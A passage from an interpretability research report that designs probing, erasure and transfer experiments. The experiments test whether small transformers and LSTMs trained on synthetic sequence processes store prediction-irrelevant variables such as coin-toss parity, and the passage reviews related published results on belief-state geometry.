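- It may answer wrongly nearly every time. A consistently reversed answer still depends on parity, so the experimenter should fit the sign on half the histories and score the other half.
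- The *ask* position may read the *off* token and suppress the lookup. Giving it the key and value of an *on* token makes the question look familiar, while the tosses keep the vectors that the network computed in *off* mode.

The same replacement in *on* sequences is the control. If the network's answers there also follow the donor's tosses, it counts the tosses again even where parity is useful, and its behaviour in *off* sequences doesn't show whether it stores idle variables in particular.

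Restricting attention during training, so that *ask* can read only the mode token and the latest toss, prevents recounting from the outset. To reply correctly in *on* sequences, the network must then carry the information *ask* needs at each toss. The experimenter can query *off* sequences under the same restriction, so conditions do not change. The result, however, concerns this modified architecture. A recurrent network needs no such restriction (own assessment).

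### Learning a task that needs the variable

The plain coin network has no token for asking about parity, so the experimenter must teach it a new task. If it already encodes parity in a form that its own layers can use, it should need fewer examples than a network that learns parity from scratch. The experimenter labels some of the 1,024 ten-toss histories with their parity, adds a new output for the label, trains all the weights, and scores the network on the other histories. Repeating this with 16 to 512 labels shows how many each network needs to reach, say, 90 per cent accuracy (own design).

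All the weights have to change. If only the new output learns, the test is just a linear probe under another name.

| Comparison network | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Same initial weights, no training | whether training on the coin helped at all |
| Trained on the Golden Mean process | whether training on any binary sequence helps as much |
| Coin network with parity erased | whether the decoded parity is what helped |
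| Coin network with a random direction erased | whether erasure itself does damage |

The third row matters most, because the erased network differs from the original only in lacking the decoded parity. Suppose the coin network needs 60 labels, the untrained one 400 and the erased one 70. Then training on the coin helped a great deal, but the decoded parity contributed almost nothing (own example). A network that has learned to output a constant may adapt more slowly than an untrained one even if it encodes parity, and only the comparison with the erased network would reveal that encoding. Each network should use the learning rate that works best for it, chosen on separate histories.

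Erasing parity means removing the right direction. Let d be the mean vector over Odd histories minus the mean over Even ones, and μ the midpoint between these means. Replacing each vector h by

h − [(h − μ)·d / |d|²] d

moves both means to μ. No linear probe then has any usable information about parity on those histories. Its average logarithmic loss on each group is at least the loss at the group's mean, because the loss is convex, and with equal means a constant answer does at least as well. Removing the probe's own weight direction achieves this only if that direction happens to be parallel to d (own derivation).

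The parity direction can differ between positions and layers, and later layers may recompute parity, so the experimenter should apply the erasure at every position and layer where parity is decodable. The erasure must also stay in place while the network learns the new task, because otherwise the original weights would restore parity on the next pass. A nonlinear trace may still survive, so the erased network will probably learn the task eventually, and the experimenter should therefore measure how many labels it needs.

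*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more general transfer test, the *inductive bias probe*. It starts from a proposed set of states, such as the possible boards in Othello, and gives each state a random label of 0 or 1. The network trains on a few labelled sequences and predicts the labels of others, and the procedure repeats with new random labels. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state, and another measures how far its answers differ between sequences that lead to different states. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

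Besides Othello, Vafa and colleagues used a walk along a line with five positions. The table compares networks first trained on next-token prediction with networks that start the labelling task from random weights.

| Network and task | Same state: untrained | Same state: trained | Different states: untrained | Different states: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, line | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
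| Recurrent (LSTM), line | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent (LSTM), Othello | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |

In Othello, next-token training did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. Yet every trained network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. Networks that scored better on the probe also learned other functions of the board better, such as which player has more discs.

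An experiment on planetary orbits gave a similar result. A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different, meaningless formula instead of Newton's law for each of five samples of solar systems.

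When learning a new task on the board game, the networks tended to give the same label to different boards that allow the same next moves. Most differences between such boards are deferred, meaning they affect only later moves. If networks ignore even these differences when they learn a new task, they should be at least as likely to ignore idle differences, which never affect any move.

However, a network can represent the distinction and still transfer poorly. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where 91 per cent of intersection vectors were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal moves. Yet they could still identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections individually, each with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A network learning from a few labels tends to generalise between neighbouring vectors, even when they differ enough for a probe to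 separate them. Vafa and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones but did not erase a decoded direction, so we can't tell from their scores how much any particular representation contributed.

The inductive bias probe is awkward for parity, because two states allow only four labellings and two of those are constant. The biased permutation process is more suitable, since its six arrangements allow 64 labellings. The experimenter can split the score for different states, as Vafa and colleagues did with legal moves, into one part for pairs of arrangements with different causal states and another for pairs that differ only in the idle order of L and M. If the network separates the idle pairs as well as the others, the idle order is available for new tasks. The score for equal states must also be high, since a network that treats every history as unique would separate the idle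 pairs too (own derivation).

### Whether an unused variable is a representation

Some philosophers would deny that any of this concerns representation. Drawing on work by Shea and by Williams, Beckmann and colleagues hold that a system represents a world only if its internal states share the world's structure and the system exploits that structure. A parity code that influences no prediction seems to fail the second condition, however well a probe can read it. It would resemble a tree's rings, from which a botanist can infer past droughts although the tree doesn't use them.

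One reply is that a capacity for later use is a real property of a system that an experimenter can measure. In the café with the running list of orders, one employee keeps track of whether the number of coffees sold is odd or even, and another doesn't. They serve customers in the same way. If the owner asks whether the number is odd or even, the first can answer at once, while the second has to go through the list.

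The reply is stronger for the unexpected query than for transfer. Transfer adds training, and enough training could teach a network to read almost any trace, so a defender of the use condition can say that the new training created the use. Comparing how many labels the network needs with and without erasure limits this objection but doesn't remove it. The unexpected query changes no weights, so if the network still answers correctly after the earlier tosses are replaced, it must already have been able to read the stored parity. However, it learned to do this for *on* sequences, where parity was useful.

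Of these tests, only propagation could show that the unmodified plain coin network uses the variable. If later positions take the earlier parity and update it correctly, the network uses the variable in its own computation, even though no prediction depends on the result. Someone who requires an effect on the output would still not call this a representation. But by that standard, no perfect predictor could represent an idle variable, so the question would be settled by definition, without an experiment.

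## Other reasons why activations may differ from the minimal predictive states

A trained network's vectors rarely match the minimal predictive states exactly, and most mismatches don't involve idle variables. A network may compute a belief in stages, store it in unusual coordinates, or learn a slightly wrong version of it. Only differences between the vectors of histories that share a causal state can be idle, so a mismatch that is the same for every history in a causal state adds no idle information (own argument).

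### Minimal generators against an approximation

The most direct evidence that networks represent a process in its smallest form comes from Riechers and colleagues. They used *generalised* hidden Markov models, which compute word probabilities with the usual product of matrices but allow negative entries. The hidden vector then need not be a probability distribution, as long as every word still gets a valid probability. Some processes have a small generalised model but no finite ordinary one. Their three main processes were:

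- Mess3, which an ordinary model with three hidden states generates.
- Bloch Walk, which has four tokens. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can.
- Moon, which has three tokens. No finite hidden Markov model and no finite-dimensional quantum system can generate it, but a generalised model with three dimensions can.

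The words "quantum" and "post-quantum" describe these smallest generators. The training data were ordinary token sequences.

Riechers and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers for each history, then fitted a linear map from the joined vectors to the beliefs of the minimal generator. They compared this fit with one that used untrained networks and one that replaced the target with the beliefs of a Markov-order-3 approximation, whose hidden state is the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk, this approximation has 4³ = 64 states, which equals the dimension of each layer's activation vector.

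Trained transformers and LSTMs fitted the minimal generator much better than untrained ones. On Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor throughout training. Riechers and colleagues also compared the angle between the true beliefs with the angle between the decoded beliefs for every pair of histories. The table gives the R² of that comparison across the two architectures.

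| Process | Minimal generator | Markov-order-3 approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mess3 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |

Two other recurrent architectures gave similar results, as did a fourth process called FRDN. FRDN has only two tokens, so its next-token forecast is a single number, but its beliefs vary in more than one dimension. The good fit there therefore supports the conclusion from Random-Random-XOR that networks keep deferred distinctions. In Mess3 and Bloch Walk, by contrast, the belief and the next-token forecast determine each other.

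None of this tests idle distinctions, because the order-3 model isn't another presentation of the process. It ignores everything before the last three tokens, so it predicts worse than the minimal generator, and training to a low loss already favors the better predictor. A test for idle distinctions needs to compare the minimal generator with a larger one that generates exactly the same process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* uses similar approximations to test whether a language model tracks a belief or only conditions on the most recent tokens, and they suit that question.

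The good fit to the minimal generator doesn't rule out idle information either. A regression uses only the part of the vector that helps predict its target. If a network tracked the qubit's belief and also stored an idle bit along a separate direction, the fit would be just as good (own derivation).

When a network's geometry is minimal, a linear probe can also miss a distinction that the network represents. In the three-token chain whose third row is the average of the other two, the forecast after a 2 is halfway between the forecasts after a 0 and a 1. A network that stored only the minimal predictive vector would therefore place its histories at three points on a line, with those ending in 2 in the middle. The three points are distinct, but a linear probe couldn't separate the middle one from the other two (own derivation).

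### Idle distinctions in networks that already exist

Riechers and colleagues published 16 trained networks, one for each pairing of four architectures with four processes, with 201 checkpoints each. In three of the processes, many histories share a causal state, so an experimenter could run a within-state probe on these networks without training anything. (The derivations in this part are own work.)

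In Bloch Walk, the belief is a pair of numbers (u, v) that starts at (0, 0). With the published parameters, the next token is 0 with probability ¼ + 0.069v and 1 with probability ¼ − 0.069v, and u plays the same role for tokens 2 and 3. If the first token is 0, v rises to 0.27, and if the second is 1, v returns to exactly zero. The histories "0, 1", "1, 0", "2, 3" and "3, 2" therefore all lead back to the starting belief, so knowing which of them occurred doesn't help predict later tokens.

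Moon has many more such histories. Its tokens are a, b and c, and two a's never occur in a row. Each a resets the belief, which then depends only on how many b's and c's have followed, not on their order. The 3,344 possible eight-token histories therefore lead to at most 45 causal states, and the 896 histories that end in a all share one state.

A suitable target is whether the first seven tokens of these 896 histories contain an odd number of b's. Exactly half of them do, and no single token correlates with the target, so a linear probe on the raw tokens cannot predict it. FRDN also has a token that resets the belief, but only 128 of its eight-token histories end in that token, which is too few for a probe on 256 joined numbers.

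If a probe decoded the target from the trained Moon network and not from its first checkpoint, the result would be worth following up. A null result would be weak evidence, because each architecture has only one trained network and there is no twin to show that these networks could have learned this parity.

### What attention computes on the way to a belief

A network's intermediate activations can differ from the ideal beliefs even when its final activations match them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports this in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The activations after the whole layer formed the fractal of ideal beliefs, but those between attention and the feed-forward network formed a different fractal.

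They explain the intermediate fractal by the fact that attention reads the earlier tokens in parallel. In place of the step-by-step ideal update, it computes a sum of separate corrections, one for each token:

r = π + Σₛ [b(zₛ)Tᵈ⁻ˢ − π]

Here π is the long-run distribution over hidden states, and b(zₛ) is the belief of an observer who has seen only the token zₛ at position s. T is the sum of the token matrices, so multiplying by Tᵈ⁻ˢ carries that belief forward to the current position d. Each bracket is how much one token by itself would shift the belief about the current state.

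In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3δ at each step, where δ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. For δ = 0.15, the factor is 0.55. The attention weights in the trained networks decayed at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens occurred. The formula matched the intermediate vectors closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range.

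Attention alone isn't enough, because the sum it computes can differ from the ideal belief. With α = 0.6 and δ = 0.15, the sum gives state A a value of 0.83 after the tokens A, A, A, whereas the ideal belief is 0.79. With the parameters of Shai and colleagues, α = 0.85 and δ = 0.05, the sum reaches 1.29 after two A's, which is too large to be a probability (own calculations). The feed-forward network has to turn these sums into correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in deeper networks, later layers refine the first layer's result.

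The number of attention heads can also change the geometry. When δ is greater than ⅓, the factor 1 − 3δ is negative, so a token's correction changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. A second head that contributed with the opposite sign solved the problem. An experimenter who finds a variable missing should first check that the architecture can compute it. This is another reason to give the twin network the same heads and layers.

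Counting dimensions can also overstate how much information the activations hold. Mess3's beliefs vary in two dimensions, but for δ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components of the final vectors explained only 71 per cent of their variance, and the first seven explained 97 per cent. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the alternating corrections cause this. Different Mess3 histories usually lead to different beliefs, so the extra dimensions are more likely to be left over from the computation than to hold information about the past that prediction doesn't need (own assessment).

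In other processes, the same kind of sum could be mistaken for an idle variable. In the latch, 80 per cent of tokens are *blank* and the idle variable is whether *up* or *down* came last. Suppose an attention head adds up the markers, counting *up* as +1 and *down* as −1, with weights multiplied by 0.8 for each token further back. In long sequences, this sum has a correlation of 0.75 with the latest marker, although the network does not track which marker came last. A raw-token baseline would reveal this only if it can weight recent tokens more heavily than old ones. Parity does not have this particular problem, because no weighted sum of fair tosses correlates with it (own calculation).

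### Beliefs stored in parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* found a different kind of mismatch. The process had five parts, three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks, and the networks represented a separate belief about each part, using about ten dimensions in total. The joint belief, which assigns a value to every combination of the parts' states, could have occupied 242 dimensions.

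At the start of training, 95 per cent of the variance in the vectors was spread over about 100 dimensions. By the end it was spread over 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed about 135. Networks with 480 numbers per position, enough to represent the full joint belief, gave much the same result, so lack of space doesn't explain the low number of dimensions. The parts also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

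A simpler case shows how this differs from the minimal predictive vector. Suppose a process has two independent parts, and an observer believes that they are in their first states with probabilities p and q. The probability that both are in their first states is the product pq. A vector that holds p and q determines this product, but no linear map can compute it from them. A linear probe for the joint belief would therefore fail, even though the network has all the information it needs for prediction. The vector also holds nothing unnecessary for prediction, because p and q each affect the forecast.

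The ten dimensions are also fewer than the minimal predictive vector needs, because every forecast must be a *linear* function of that vector, while a network can compute forecasts nonlinearly. Storing the parts separately suits a transformer's output layer, which produces log-probabilities by adding contributions. The probability of a combined token is the product of its parts' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each part (own derivation).

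When the experimenters replaced some tokens at random, separate beliefs about the parts were no longer enough for optimal prediction. An observer can't be sure which tokens were replaced, but a token that looks implausible for one part probably was, which makes it weak evidence about the other parts too. The beliefs about the parts therefore become correlated, and ten dimensions can't represent these correlations.

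The networks nevertheless started with the separate form at every noise level from 0.001 to 0.5. Their vectors collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps and expanded only later, as further training lowered the loss. With 20 per cent of tokens replaced, the vectors stayed close to the ten-dimensional form. In this kind of mismatch, the vectors omit information that would improve the forecast, rather than store information that wouldn't.

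The collapse from 100 dimensions to 11 is the best evidence so far that training removes surplus information, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about idle variables:

- An idle bit could sit in the 5 per cent of the variance that the count leaves out, and a linear probe might still decode it.
- The networks trained without weight decay, so nothing directly shrank the directions that they didn't use. Those directions may have lost their share of the variance only because the useful ones grew. The absolute variance in the leftover directions, measured throughout training, would settle this (own assessment).
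- The result is less sharp in recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about ten dimensions and one with 64 units about 16, while LSTMs already spread out at 32 units.

The same study isolated the dimensions that belong to one part by holding the symbols of the other four parts fixed, varying only the symbols of the fifth, and analysing how the vectors changed. This method would also suit idle variables well. In the Mess3-and-coin process, an experimenter could hold the Mess3 tokens fixed and vary only the tosses. Every remaining difference between the vectors would then be idle, because the tosses never affect a forecast. Much of this difference may come from single tosses, especially the latest, whose token enters the vector directly. Subtracting what single tosses explain would leave the effects of combinations of tosses, such as parity (own design).

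The embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, are worth checking before fitting a probe. In the five-part process, the trained embeddings varied along only about 12 directions, just enough to identify each part's symbol, with two directions for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk. In the Mess3-and-coin process, two tokens that share a Mess3 symbol and differ only in the toss have the same effect on every forecast. If training gave them identical embeddings, no later layer could compute parity, which would explain a null result. Training does not directly favor identical embeddings, so some difference will probably survive from the initial weights (own derivation).

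### Training towards something other than the ideal

A network may also converge to beliefs that are slightly wrong. In the 16 shorter runs of the Mess3 scaling study by Farrugia-Roberts, both the excess loss and the error of a probe for the ideal beliefs fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training reduced each by a roughly constant factor. In the single run of 100 million steps, the probe error kept falling for about the first 30 million, later rose, and then seemed to level off.

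Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size can't compute the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may approach a nearby representation that it can compute. The error can then fall below its final value before rising to it. For example, if the ideal is at 0 on a line and the network starts at 10 and settles at −1, its squared error falls from 100 to 0 as it passes the ideal, then rises to 1. This accounts for the shape of the curve, but a simple version of the model didn't match the measurements quantitatively, and the evidence for the rise comes from one run.

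Probe error could rise because the network's belief about the Mess3 state is slightly wrong or because the network has begun to store something else. Mess3 alone can't separate these explanations, since its histories almost never share a causal state, but the Mess3-and-coin process can. If the belief is slightly wrong, the error should be the same whatever the tosses were, whereas storing information about the tosses that doesn't help prediction would make the vectors for different toss sequences diverge (own derivation).

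Farrugia-Roberts found that improvement in the representations correlated with improvement in prediction, but noted that the study doesn't establish a causal link.

### From patterns of results to further experiments

The differences between the decoding scores of the coin network and its controls matter more than any single score. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, for example, compared a student model that tracked the hidden variable with a control model that had seen text from all eight states just as often. After enough tokens in one state, the control could estimate fairly well which state was active. The student's R² was only about 0.08 higher, a gap the paper attributes to the student's knowledge of how one state constrains the next. Most of the student's score therefore came from recognising the text of each state.

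The table below lists the main patterns for parity, and more than one row may apply. It assumes that all scores use the same position, probe family and threshold, and that the probe has passed the baselines for raw tokens and shuffled labels. If parity is decodable in the untrained network, the experimenter should address that first, because it undermines a positive result in any trained network.

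The result in the fifth row is the easiest to produce by accident. With 201 checkpoints and 512 held-out histories, the best of 201 independent probes performing at chance would score about 56 per cent (own calculation). The true inflation is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but a brief peak of that size is not meaningful evidence. A peak that recurs at the same stage in several runs would be more interesting, especially if the network's predictions don't depend on parity at that stage.

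There is evidence that training compresses a network's vectors, so the first row is the most likely outcome for the plain coin, provided that the twin learns its task. The readings and proposed experiments are this report's own.

| Where the probe decodes parity | Most likely reading | Next experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful twin only | The network doesn't keep parity when parity has no use | Probe a query-trained network at its tosses, to see whether this architecture stores even deferred parity there |
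| Twin and coin network | A candidate for a detached representation | Repeat with new seeds and fresh sequences at every step, then edit parity at one toss and follow it to later tosses |
| Neither | The twin didn't learn parity, or the probe can't read it | Measure how much of the available reduction in loss the twin achieved. If most of it, change the probe; if little, shorten the sequences or raise ε |
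| Untrained network too | Random weights already make parity readable | Use a more restricted probe, and measure what the trained vectors add to the untrained ones |
| Coin network, only in the middle of training | Temporary prediction errors, a passing stage of learning, or chance | Repeat with new seeds at a checkpoint fixed in advance, and test whether the predictions depend on parity at that point |
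| Gated processes only, in their *off* sequences | Circuit sharing with the *on* sequences | Train a network on *off* sequences alone, and another with separate weights for each mode |
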